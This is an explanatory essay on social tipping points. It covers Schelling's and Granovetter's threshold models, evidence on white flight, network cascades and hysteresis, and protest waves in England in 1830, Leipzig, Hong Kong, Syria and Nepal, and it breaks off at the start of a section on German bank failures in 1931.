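# Tipping points in social systems: how local disruptions become catastrophes

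## What a social tipping point is

A social tipping point is a threshold past which a small further change sets off a large, self-reinforcing social shift that is often hard to reverse. Social scientists apply the idea to events that seem out of proportion to their triggers, such as a riot that grows out of one arrest or a run that empties a bank in days. The term entered the social sciences in the 1950s through research on race and housing in American cities. Researchers have tested the idea in that setting ever since, and their results are more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

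### White flight and its tests

The political scientist Morton Grodzins described the pattern in *Metropolitan Segregation* (Scientific American, 1957). As Black families moved from the South into the big cities and white families left for the suburbs, neighbourhoods changed one by one. White residents who would tolerate a few Black neighbours began to leave once the Black share of the area or building passed a critical level, which Grodzins called the "tip point". The level varied from place to place, but he thought nearly every white American had one. He relied on a study of Chicago by Otis and Beverly Duncan, who found no mixed neighbourhood between 1940 and 1950 in which the change from white to Black occupancy had stopped. Grodzins also noted that suburbs kept Black buyers away with zoning rules, hostile building inspectors and sometimes violence, so the growing demand for housing fell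 on a few city districts. Later models mostly leave this out, but he wrote that fewer areas would have tipped if Black families had been free to live wherever they could afford.

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied a mechanism in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He imagined one neighbourhood that everybody would like to live in. Each person leaves when the ratio of the other group to their own exceeds their limit, and comes back when it falls again. The least tolerant leave first. His opening example has 100 white people and 50 Black people. The most tolerant white person accepts two Black residents for every white one, the least tolerant accepts none, and the others' limits are spread evenly in between. Together, the *n* most tolerant white people will accept up to 2*n*(1 − *n*/100) Black neighbours, which is 50 when *n* is 50, about 37 when *n* is 75, and 18 when *n* is 90. Black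 residents have the same spread of limits.

Many mixtures, such as 25 and 25, would satisfy everyone in them, but none lasts. Outsiders who would also be content there move in, and eventually one group pulls ahead in numbers and a few members of the other leave. Their leaving worsens the ratio for those who stay, so a few more leave, and the area ends up all white or all Black. If each group has 100 members and people are much more tolerant, with the most tolerant accepting a ratio of up to five to one, a mixture of 80 and 80 is stable. The all-white state is also stable, and the area would shift from it to the mixture only if more than 25 Black residents moved in together.

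In Schelling's model, a neighbourhood can become segregated even if nobody wants it to. Schelling pointed out that the same curves describe people who prefer mixed neighbourhoods, as long as they have some limit. A neighbourhood's tipping point depends on the whole spread of its residents' limits, not just the typical one. People at the time often spoke of 20% Black as the level white residents would tolerate, but in an earlier version of the work, *Models of Segregation* (1969), nothing dramatic has to happen at 20%.

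Direct evidence came much later. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) used US census figures from 1970 to 2000 for 35,000 to 40,000 tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in more than 100 metropolitan areas. They compared the change in each tract's white population over a decade, as a percentage of all its residents at the start, with its starting minority share, which included everyone except non-Hispanic whites. Each city's candidate tipping point was the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. People who search data for a break tend to find one, so the researchers used a random two-thirds of each city's tracts to locate the break and the remaining third to measure its size.

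The estimated tipping points averaged a minority share of about 12% in the 1970s and a little over 14% in the 1990s, with a typical range of 5% to 20%. Just past the tipping point, white population growth was lower by 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. Tipping points were higher where white residents expressed more tolerant attitudes in surveys. Other things equal, the difference in attitudes between San Diego and Memphis corresponded to a difference of about 7.5 percentage points in the tipping point. Kollmann, Marsiglio and colleagues (2021) list later studies that used the same method and found tipping in other periods and countries.

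Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census database and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He fitted a flexible curve to the change in white share between 1970 and 2000 across some 41,000 tracts. The whitest neighbourhoods had the biggest falls, whereas under Schelling's account they should have stayed white while those below some threshold lost their white residents. When Easterly let the curve shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, only one, Johnson City in Tennessee, had a tipping point. The white share fell by 50 percentage points or more in almost a tenth of neighbourhoods. Easterly attributed these changes mainly to white families moving from central cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs. He also argued that a break at one point is necessary but not sufficient for tipping, because the neighbourhood must also go on to a very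 different end state.

A newer re-analysis, *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025), partly explains the conflict. It repeats the 2008 method but separates the tracts by location. It treats thinly populated tracts as suburban and divides the city tracts into those within two tracts of the edge of a minority cluster and those farther away.

| Change in white population growth at the tipping point (percentage points) | All tracts | City, near a minority cluster | City, farther away | Suburban |
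|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −12.1 | −6.8 | −1.8 | −13.8 |
| 1980s | −13.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −19.6 |
| 1990s | −7.3 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.3 |

White families were moving to the suburbs in large numbers in the first two decades, and fewer of them chose tracts that already had minority residents. The large suburban figures for those decades reflect this choice and have little to do with flight. City tracts far from any minority cluster are the cleanest test of Schelling's model of a single neighbourhood, and the break there is indistinguishable from zero until the 1990s. In city tracts near the clusters, the break is real but averages only about 5 points, even though these tracts changed the most. In the 1970s, the white share fell by 25 points or more in nearly a quarter of them, compared with fewer than 4% of suburban tracts.

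The case that gave the concept its name supports a milder version of the idea than the textbook one. White residents responded to who lived nearby, mostly along the edges of existing Black and minority districts, but a sharp threshold explains only a small part of the change. The general move to the suburbs explains much of the rest.

### What counts as tipping

The dispute over neighbourhoods shows why the term needs a clear definition. A tipping point in the full sense has four features. First, it has a threshold, a level of some quantity below which the system absorbs disturbances and above which it doesn't. Second, past the threshold there is a feedback in which each departure, default or defection makes the next more likely. Third, the effect is out of proportion to the last small cause, because the feedback causes most of the change. Fourth, the change is hard to reverse, because removing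 the cause does not by itself restore the earlier state.

A tipping point is the condition under which a cascade, a chain in which each failure causes further ones, keeps going. Many cascades stop after two or three steps without meeting that condition. Large shocks and gradual trends can also resemble tipping, though less closely. An earthquake can flatten a city without any feedback, and a gradual trend, such as the movement of people to the suburbs, can completely transform a place in thirty years without crossing a threshold.

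A common shock, one cause that hits many units at once, is the hardest thing to tell apart from tipping. If twenty farms fail in the same summer, each failure may have helped cause the next (contagion), or there may have been a drought. The totals can't distinguish the two, but the order and location of the failures can help. Under contagion, the farms that traded with or borrowed from the first to fail should fail next, while in a drought the farms with the driest land should fail, whoever their partners are. Davis and colleagues in effect ran this check when they mapped where white residents left and found the departures bunched along the borders. Even that pattern isn't conclusive. Schelling noted that lenders and estate agents who would not serve Black buyers in all-white areas might become less reluctant once a few had moved in, which would steer demand into the same few districts. Borders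 would then change fastest even if white residents paid little attention to their neighbours.

Critics object that people apply the term to societies far too loosely. An engineer can load a beam until it buckles and then repeat the test. A revolution happens once, and after any fast change somebody can announce that a tipping point was crossed. Easterly closed his paper with a warning against treating the phrase as a sufficient explanation of segregation. Schelling himself admitted that in few, if any, of his diagrams was it clear what one should call the tipping point, since discontinuities turned up in several places. There is a statistical version of the complaint as well. In census data a steep but continuous response looks much like a true break, and when Davis and colleagues tried a stricter test for a break, they found none that they could distinguish from zero. (They add that this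 may be taking the idea of a strict break too seriously.)

Card and colleagues had answered part of this in advance. Neighbourhoods within a city tip at different levels, and census boundaries don't match the areas people think of as their neighbourhood, so averaging would turn even perfectly sharp thresholds into a steep slope. They therefore counted a steep slope as evidence of tipping. This seems a fair answer on sharpness, but it doesn't address feedback, the part of the definition that explains the change. Anyone who calls an event a tipping point should be able to name the feedback and give some reason to think the change would have stayed small without it.

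### Thresholds in a crowd

The simplest model of such a feedback, from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), describes a riot. Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group that person must see join before joining too. At that point, the benefits of taking part begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Instigators have a threshold of zero and will riot alone. People with a lot to lose from an arrest may have thresholds of 80% or 90%.

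A crowd of 100 people might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other rioters. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. That change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of attitudes would find almost no difference between the two crowds, even though only one of them becomes a riot.

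The example is deliberately fragile, and real people behave less mechanically. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such gaps, and so more predictable. In the altered crowd, if anyone joins on a whim, there are two rioters, so both people with threshold 2 join and the chain reaction resumes. Researchers have since also looked for thresholds in laboratory groups.

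Granovetter's arithmetic applies to other groups too. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of a group whose thresholds are at or below *x*. If a share *x* takes part now, *F*(*x*) will take part in the next round, and participation settles where *F*(*x*) = *x*. On a graph, this is where the curve of *F* meets the diagonal. In the first crowd, whenever *r* people are rioting, *r* + 1 people have thresholds of *r* or less, so the curve stays one person above the diagonal until it reaches 100. In the second crowd, the curve meets the diagonal at one person, so the riot doesn't grow beyond that.

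Where the curve passes from above the diagonal to below, the crossing is stable and small disturbances fade. Where it passes from below to above, the crossing is a tipping point, and the system moves away from it in either direction. In Easterly's neighbourhood example, the minimum white share that white residents insist on follows a bell curve with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and white families get first refusal on every home. The curve then crosses the diagonal upwards at about 86% white and downwards at about 99%. A neighbourhood that starts at 88% white goes to 90%, 94%, 97% and 99% in successive rounds. One that starts at 84% goes to 82%, 75%, 48% and then almost to zero, even though the average white resident would have been happy at 75%.

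The size of a collapse depends on how close together people's thresholds are. Easterly also works through a population split into three equal groups, who insist on a neighbourhood that is at least 30%, 60% and 90% white respectively. That neighbourhood has three tipping points and four resting places, and crossing any one tipping point only moves it down to the next resting place. A large collapse needs many people with nearly the same threshold, so that whatever dislodges one of them soon dislodges the others.

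### Thresholds in a network

In Granovetter's crowd everybody can see everybody else, but most people, firms and banks respond only to the few they deal with. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each unit a threshold and a limited set of neighbours in a randomly wired network. A unit switches, from working to failed or from quiet to protesting, when the share of its neighbours that have switched reaches its threshold.

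If a unit has *k* neighbours, one failed neighbour is 1/*k* of them, so a single failure can make the unit fail only if its threshold is 1/*k* or lower. At a threshold of 0.18, one failure is enough for any unit with up to five neighbours, since 1/5 is 0.20, but units with six or more need at least two, since 1/6 is about 0.167. Watts calls a unit vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. A small trigger becomes a large cascade when enough vulnerable units are connected to one another for the failure to spread far through them alone. The better-connected units then have several failed neighbours each and start to fail too.

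This is why cascades need an intermediate number of links. Whitney, in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, puts the lower limit at about one link per unit on average. Below that, the network splits into fragments, and a failure can't spread beyond the fragment it began in. There is an upper limit because units with many neighbours are harder to tip. With 20 neighbours and a threshold of 0.18, a unit stands until four of them have failed, and a lone trigger almost never produces four failures around the same unit. The exact upper limit depends on the threshold. Just below it, nearly every shock fizzles out but a rare one takes down most of the network, so even a hundred small failures are little help in predicting what the next shock will do.

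The result depends on units reacting to the *share* of their neighbours who have failed. This is plausible for someone deciding whether a protest is safe to join, or for a bank that has spread its loans over many borrowers. It doesn't fit a rumour or a computer virus, where one contact is enough however many other neighbours stay healthy, so extra links only help it spread.

### Loop gain, hysteresis and the routes to tipping

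Loop gain is the size of each round of a feedback relative to the round before. Suppose 100 households leave a district, and each departure causes, on average, half of another. The next rounds bring about 50, 25 and 12 departures, and the total approaches 200. For any gain *g* below one, the total is the first round divided by (1 − *g*), so a gain of 0.8 gives 500 departures and a gain of 0.9 gives 1,000. With a gain of 1.1, the next rounds grow to 110, 121 and 133 departures. Ten rounds after the first, more than 1,800 households have left, and the process stops only when no households remain or something interrupts it.

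The step from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the damage without tipping the system. A surprisingly large effect from a small cause is therefore weak evidence of a tipping point, because a strong feedback that dies out can also produce one.

The steepness of the threshold curve is a measure of loop gain. In the bell-curve neighbourhood, the gain is a little over two at the 86% crossing, so a small displacement there more than doubles every round. At the 99% resting place the gain is about 0.2, so a small displacement shrinks to about a fifth of its size each round. Because the gain changes as the system moves, a cascade can start fast and then stall halfway.

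Hysteresis means that reversing the change that tipped a system does not restore its earlier state. A graph of the system's state against the pressure on it would show two roughly level lines, a higher one that covers low to medium pressure and a lower one that covers medium to high pressure. At medium pressure, the system can be in either state. As the pressure rises, a system on the upper line stays there until the line ends, then drops to the lower one. Easing the pressure slightly does not bring it back. The system returns to the upper line only when the pressure falls to the point where the lower line ends, which may be far below the pressure at which it dropped.

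In the bell-curve example, the pressure is the white share that the average white resident insists on. At 75% the neighbourhood settles at about 99% white, and at 78% at about 97%. At 79% the upper stable state no longer exists and the white population drains away. White residents would return one household at a time only if the average demand fell to about 21%. The width of that gap comes from an invented curve and is not an estimate for a real city, but Card and colleagues reach the same qualitative result in their own model, where tipping usually continues even if demand shifts back far enough to make a mixed neighbourhood possible again. Schelling saw that a large enough group acting together can get "over the hump" between two stable states when no individual would go first.

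The same picture shows three ways for a system to tip. In the first, pressure rises gradually until the upper line ends, as when average demand drifts from 75% to 79%. The last increase is no bigger than the earlier ones, but whoever causes it tends to get the blame for the whole collapse. This gradual approach can give some warning, because a system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as it nears the end of its line.

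A single large shock can also tip the system while the pressure on it stays the same. With the average demand still at 75%, a new housing estate that cut the white share from 99% to 85% at once would be enough, because 85% is below the 86% crossing. The neighbourhood would recover from an estate half that size.

The remaining route depends on speed. A system may be able to adapt to a slow change but fail if the same change comes quickly. Suppose a bank can sell 5% of its loans each month at a fair price. If depositors withdraw half their money over ten months, the bank shrinks and survives. If they withdraw it in a week, the bank has to sell its loans at whatever price it can get, the losses frighten the depositors who had meant to stay, and the bank fails. The total withdrawn is the same in both cases, so the failure could not be predicted from a rule about how much money a bank can afford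 to lose.

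## Protests that spread: England in 1830, East Germany in 1989, Syria in 2011

Granovetter's crowd of a hundred is imaginary, and in real waves of protest it is hard to tell contagion from a common shock. The English farm riots of 1830 are unusually useful for separating the two, because news of them travelled slowly enough for researchers to trace it week by week. The protests in East Germany in 1989 and Syria in 2011 are less well measured but had far larger consequences. In all three countries the protests began locally. The English riots helped bring about a limited reform of Parliament, the East German marches brought down a government without a war, and the Syrian uprising became a war that killed several hundred thousand people.

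### England: threshing machines and the vote

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and took their name from Captain Swing, an invented avenger whose name was signed to many of the threatening letters that farmers received. Over the next few months, farm labourers burned barns and haystacks, smashed threshing machines, demanded higher wages and extorted money in about 3,000 incidents. Most of the rioters owned no land and worked for daily or weekly wages. Threshing by hand, beating the grain out of its husks with a flail, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, but a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five.

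Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether the machines caused the unrest. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned one and added those listed in agricultural surveys. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others. This gap alone is weak evidence that the machines caused riots, because farmers might have bought machines in places that were restless for other reasons, or avoided buying them where they feared trouble.

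Comparing parishes by soil type avoids this problem. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers preferred to sow it on light soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with none. Before 1830, the two kinds of parish had been about equally quiet.

The evidence that threshing machines caused riots is much stronger than the evidence on how many riots each one caused. The soil-based estimate is that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably too high because most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. If the records include about one machine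 in nine, each machine would have led to closer to 0.7 more riots.

Machines also mattered less where labourers had somewhere else to go. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Voth, in an interview with the American Economic Association, compared the riots to a wildfire: someone will always throw a match, and the thing to explain is why the forest was dry. (He and Caprettini add that later technologies have mostly displaced smaller groups of workers, and more gradually.)

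Underlying conditions such as poverty don't explain how the riots spread. In *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021) followed 10,335 parishes through 40 weeks and in effect compared each parish with itself. A parish's soil and poverty hardly changed from week to week, but the number of riots within 10 kilometres, about as far as a labourer would normally travel, did. One extra riot nearby raised a parish's expected number of riots the following week by 0.0029, more than half the usual weekly level of 0.0054. The estimate barely changed when the researchers also accounted for changes within each parish from one ten-week block to the next.

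The average parish had 34 neighbours within that distance, so one riot led to about 0.1 more in the district a week later. This is a loop gain measured in a real uprising, and at 0.1 the unrest dies out almost at once. But the average includes many weeks in which little happened. Aidt and colleagues put the gain at about 1.7 in the middle weeks, at the height of the wave, and it fell sharply after early December. The 1.7 comes from comparing parishes that had at least one riot nearby with parishes that had none, so it describes a riot in a quiet district. One more riot in a district already full of them would have added less. Even so, it is rare to see a feedback rise above one and fall back below it within a single winter.

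Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021) estimated in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* that spread between places more than tripled the direct effect of local conditions. In a simple feedback loop, a tripling corresponds to a loop gain of about two-thirds, which is between the 40-week average and the November peak.

People carried news of the riots on foot. Parishes near a fair had more riots the week after it, and nearly all of this effect came from fairs held near earlier riots. Coach stops and local newspapers made no detectable difference. Acts that a few people could copy, such as arson and threatening letters, spread about twice as strongly as machine-breaking and other acts that needed a crowd. Riots also spread more easily into parishes that had recently sent petitions to Parliament, which suggests that local activists helped them spread.

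A parish whose riots led to arrests had fewer riots the following week, but its neighbours rioted just as much as if nobody had been arrested. Local policing could therefore suppress riots in one parish without stopping their spread. Aidt and colleagues conclude that people copied their neighbours without considering whether those neighbours had been arrested. Another possible explanation is that news of an arrest travelled more slowly than news of a fire.

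The wave ended early in 1831 because small parishes ran out of machines and barns to attack, spring brought work, and a new government arrested 2,000 people within a month. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

That same government, led by the Whig Earl Grey, wanted to reform Parliament. The riots peaked between two general elections, in the summer of 1830 and the spring of 1831. At most 3% of the English could vote, and no farm labourers were among them. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farmland, so some voters had riots on their doorstep and others had none. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used the difference. Between the two elections, the average share of a constituency's seats that went to pro-reform candidates rose from 43% to 57%, and riots within 10 kilometres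 account for about half of the rise. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to account for all of it. Local riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, as they should if they merely happened in places that already leaned towards reform. (Distress does not always help moderates, as the German elections of the early 1930s showed.)

The bill that became the Great Reform Act of 1832 passed its crucial vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and the election that followed gave its supporters a solid majority. The House of Lords then rejected it. Grey resigned in May 1832, riots broke out in the industrial cities, and the king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. The Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but farm labourers still could not vote.

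Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found much less evidence that the riots influenced the vote of March 1831, which the bill survived by a majority of one. Grey had told the Lords that he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution", but members of Parliament whose constituencies had seen rural violence did not vote differently from the rest. Urban violence swayed members somewhat, and petitions and peaceful meetings swayed them more. Both findings can be true, because most members did not live in the places they represented and the voters did. The Swing riots therefore probably influenced the election, which was one of several points at which the bill could have failed.

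### East Germany: opinions in hiding

English labourers made no secret of what they wanted. Under a dictatorship people usually do, and a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on that fact. In his model each person must side in public with either the government or the opposition. Call the share of people who openly back the opposition *S*, and call the strength of one person's private preference for it *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. That person joins the opposition once

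*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) is greater than *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* is the reward for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. These rewards include company, support and a sense of importance, and each grows with the size of its camp. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public stand gets closer to their private view. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so each person has a value of *S* at which they switch. This value is Granovetter's threshold, derived here from the person's private view and the rewards on each side. People who loathe the government switch early, and its sincere supporters hold out longest.

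Since *x* is hidden, nobody can see how close the next person is to switching. A government that almost everyone dislikes can look like one that almost everyone accepts, and a small rise in visible opposition can then lead many more people to join. Kuran's main example was Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978, a month before the Shah left, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. After a revolution people talk openly about their grievances, so historians can find plenty of causes, and the event comes to look inevitable.

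Kuran applied the theory to the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 in his article *Now out of Never*. The theory is very hard to refute. If a government survives, its people may have liked it or may have been hiding their dislike. Interviews after a government falls don't settle the matter, because by then people have good reason to say they were always against it. Testing the theory requires a case in which outsiders can watch the opposition grow.

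In the summer of 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through neighbouring countries, and in Leipzig people who had stayed began to gather after the Monday prayers for peace at St Nicholas' Church. On 25 September they marched on the city's ring road for the first time, and the surprised police did nothing. Two pages from the Museum in der Runden Ecke, *September 25, 1989* and *October 2, 1989*, put the crowd at about 5,000 that day and up to 20,000 a week later. About 70,000 people came on 9 October, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*. The Global Nonviolent Action Database gives 120,000 for 16 October and 320,000 for 23 October, although *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives 250,000 for the later date. By these rough counts, the crowd about quadrupled in the first week, more than tripled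 in the second and then about doubled in each of the next two. Leipzig had only about half a million inhabitants, so the crowd could not have kept growing at that rate for much longer.

East Germans marched on thirteen Mondays in a row in the autumn of 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, according to Lohmann (1997), *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, and the Wall fell three days later. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and argued that each march showed people who had stayed at home how many others thought badly of the regime. On this view, a crowd has an effect when it is larger than people expected, and a greater effect when it includes ordinary citizens as well as known dissidents, who would have marched anyway. Later marches revealed less, and turnout slowly faded. The decline fits her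 account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people stopped marching once they had got most of what they wanted.

Her 1997 essay includes a small model that shows how much depends on expectations. Ten people live under a government that will fall if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of joining, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the full value of a new government. Nobody joins out of solidarity, so a person joins only if the chance of being the decisive third rebel, which is the chance that exactly two of the other nine join, is greater than their cost. Everyone's expectations turn out to be right in three outcomes: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of 3.6%, or each joins with a probability of 28%. The government falls about 0.5% of the time at 3.6% and 57% of the time at 28%, with the same people and costs. The 3.6% outcome is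 a tipping point because slightly higher expectations rise to 28% and slightly lower ones fall to zero.

Lohmann wrote the essay against the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who thought that East Germans had marched because they overestimated their own influence. He and his colleagues had surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed that their participation would make a difference. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, which also used a survey from that autumn, singled out political discontent combined with a sense of personal influence among the incentives to take part. Lohmann objected that her model produces protest without any such illusion, and that people who have just won a revolution will naturally remember having made a difference. Opp replied that we still learn more about real protesters from a survey than from a formal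 model with no data. He has a point, but the objection about hindsight is serious, since a survey taken a year later can't show what people believed when they marched.

Neither theory covers how the police would respond. In June 1953 half a million East Germans had risen against the same government, and troops put the revolt down. On 9 October 1989 the authorities again threatened force, and many people in Leipzig feared a massacre, but the leadership held back and the march was peaceful. Protest then spread across the country. A study reported by the Berliner Zeitung (2025) traced the spread through the churches, with Leipzig as the hub. Pressure also came from elsewhere, as in the northern town of Schwerin, where factory workers pushed a small and hesitant opposition group into holding its first march. More people had marched in 1953 than in early October 1989, and what visibly set 1989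 apart was that the authorities held back.

### Hong Kong: when a bigger crowd puts people off

Every version of the threshold account so far assumes that people are more willing to join if they expect others to. For riots, Granovetter's reason was that a bigger crowd lowers each person's chance of arrest. Few researchers had tested the assumption on people deciding whether to go to a real protest.

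In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied university students in Hong Kong before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would, with a reward for accurate guesses. One day before the march, they gave a random subset of the students true information about other people's plans, then asked for a new guess. Because this subset was random, differences in turnout between the groups could not come from the students' politics or courage. The result, also reported in the working paper *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, was the opposite of what Granovetter and Kuran would predict. Students became less likely to go when they learned to expect a larger turnout, and more likely when they learned to expect a smaller one.

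The Hong Kong result is a problem for Kuran's version. His protesters ignore whether they will change the outcome, because one person has so little effect, so a larger opposition can only make joining more attractive to them. Lohmann's protesters do consider the outcome, and her model allows for the Hong Kong result. The chance of being the decisive third rebel is highest, at 31%, when each of the others has a 22% chance of joining. If that chance rises to 50%, the probability of being decisive falls to 7%, and a sensible person with something else to do stays at home. Higher expected turnout therefore encourages people to join only until the protest looks big enough to work without them, after which it discourages them.

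The July march was legal and held every year, and marchers in 2016 ran little risk of arrest, so a large crowd added little to their safety, whereas it may have added a great deal in Leipzig on 9 October. The experiment also changed the students' beliefs about total turnout, which is different from seeing friends join. In the Swing riots, influence spread between neighbours and through conversations at fairs.

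Three years later the same city had one of the largest protest waves in its history. Organisers claimed about a million marchers on 9 June 2019 and nearly two million a week later. Police estimates were far lower but also rose. This doesn't overturn the experiment, because police had fired tear gas and rubber bullets at protesters between the two marches, which gave people a new reason to come. A population in which expected turnout discourages people from protesting one year can still produce a rapidly growing wave of protest when the grievance and the danger change.

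The threshold account still describes some protests, but it can't be assumed for all of them. Determining whether the feedback is positive or negative requires evidence about the particular case. Where people stay home because they expect a large turnout, the feedback is negative and no cascade follows.

### Syria: how a protest became a war

Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010, had come as a huge surprise. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, did not expect the uprisings to reach Syria. In January 2011 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that his country was stable.

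A few weeks later, security police in Daraa, a southern city near the Jordanian border, arrested and tortured a group of teenagers over anti-government graffiti. After their families' appeals failed, a crowd marched on 18 March to demand the teenagers' release, and security forces shot several people dead. The funerals drew larger crowds, security forces fired on some of those too, and the new deaths led to more funerals. By the end of the month people were protesting in Latakia, Homs and the suburbs of Damascus.

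In Daraa, the state's violence supplied the grievance for the next protest, whereas in Leipzig each march had encouraged the next by showing that people could march and come home. The Syrian government tried to undo the original cause by releasing the teenagers within days, and in April it lifted a state of emergency that had lasted 48 years. By then protesters were demanding the fall of the government, and concessions that might have satisfied a few families in early March did not end the protests.

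Up to this point Syria had a protest cascade, and most protest cascades do not end in civil war. Several further things had to happen. In late April the army besieged Daraa with tanks, then attacked other cities. Soldiers who refused to fire on civilians deserted, and on 29 July a group of officers announced the Free Syrian Army. Local men took up arms to protect their neighbourhoods. The government released Islamist prisoners, some of whom went on to lead armed groups. Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah then fought for Assad, and Russia sent its air force in 2015. Turkey, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United States supported various rebels. Outside money and weapons let each side keep fighting when it would otherwise have lost or had to negotiate.

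Nearly all the killing in Syria came after the protests had turned into an armed conflict. In December 2011, after nine months of protest and repression, the UN's human rights chief put the number of dead at more than 5,000. In 2022 the UN's human rights office estimated that the war had killed 306,887 civilians between March 2011 and March 2021, about 1.5% of the prewar population. Counts that include fighters exceed half a million. Assad fled the country in December 2024, when rebels took Damascus.

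Repression sometimes stopped protests and sometimes helped them spread. Force put down the East German revolt of 1953, and it helped to end the Swing riots. But when English courts and troops acted, the riots were already running out of targets and had no outside backers. In 1953 Soviet tanks arrived almost at once and in overwhelming force. The Syrian government used enough violence to enrage people across the country but could not hold every city at the same time, and part of its army refused to carry out its orders. In 1989 the East German leadership could no longer count on Soviet troops. Each government's choice depended on what its soldiers and allies would do. The protesters could not know this in advance, and perhaps the rulers did not know either.

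Some scientists think drought had made Syria prone to an uprising before the police in Daraa triggered one. In *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought*, Kelley and colleagues (2015) argued that the drought of 2007 to 2010 was the worst in the country's instrumental record, that climate change had made a drought of that severity two to three times as likely, and that crop failures had driven as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside to the edges of the cities.

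Selby and colleagues (2017), in *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited*, disputed nearly every link. They traced the figure of 1.5 million to weak sources and preferred an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 migrant families. They also pointed to economic causes, such as the government's removal of fuel subsidies in 2008, and found no good evidence that migrants from the drought had played a leading part in the early protests. The geography partly supports them. The drought did its worst damage in the north-east, and the uprising began in the far south-west, but some migrants had settled around Daraa, so the drought could still have contributed. It may well have made the country poorer and angrier, but the case that it caused the uprising is weak. The case that it caused the war is weaker, because the war also depended on what the army, the armed groups and foreign governments did after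 the uprising began.

### Nepal: two days in September 2025

Six and a half weeks passed between Leipzig's first march on the ring road and the fall of the Wall, and the Swing riots took more than three months to peak. Nepal's protests in September 2025 moved faster. On 4 September the government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already angry about corruption and the wealth of politicians' children. On Monday 8 September thousands of them marched in Kathmandu, and police shot and killed 19 people that day, most of them in the capital. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds set fire to the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest. By Friday a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, had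 become interim prime minister, after young activists debated candidates on the chat platform Discord.

As in Daraa, the concession came quickly and made no difference, because the shootings had already replaced the ban as the reason to protest. In 1830 the government in England took three months to respond and could still end the riots, while the Nepali government fell about a day after the first deaths. Such speed leaves less time to intervene and makes the event harder to study. Aidt and colleagues chose to study a wave of riots from 1830 partly because unrest now tends to spread within a day or two, which leaves too little variation over time to tell whether people are copying one another or reacting to the same thing. In Nepal millions of people lost the same platforms on the same day and could watch footage of the same shootings within hours. Some of those who came out on the Tuesday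 were following their friends and others would have come anyway, but there is no obvious way to tell how many of each.

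## Germany in 1931: from one bank's failure to votes for the Nazi party

Bank failures are easier to trace than protests like Nepal's, because banks and firms keep records of who deals with whom. In July 1931 Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany, failed and set off a run on the banking system. A year later the Nazi party won 37% of the vote and became the largest party in parliament. Economists have used records of Danatbank's branches and clients to estimate how much the bank's failure contributed to that election result.

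### From Vienna to Berlin

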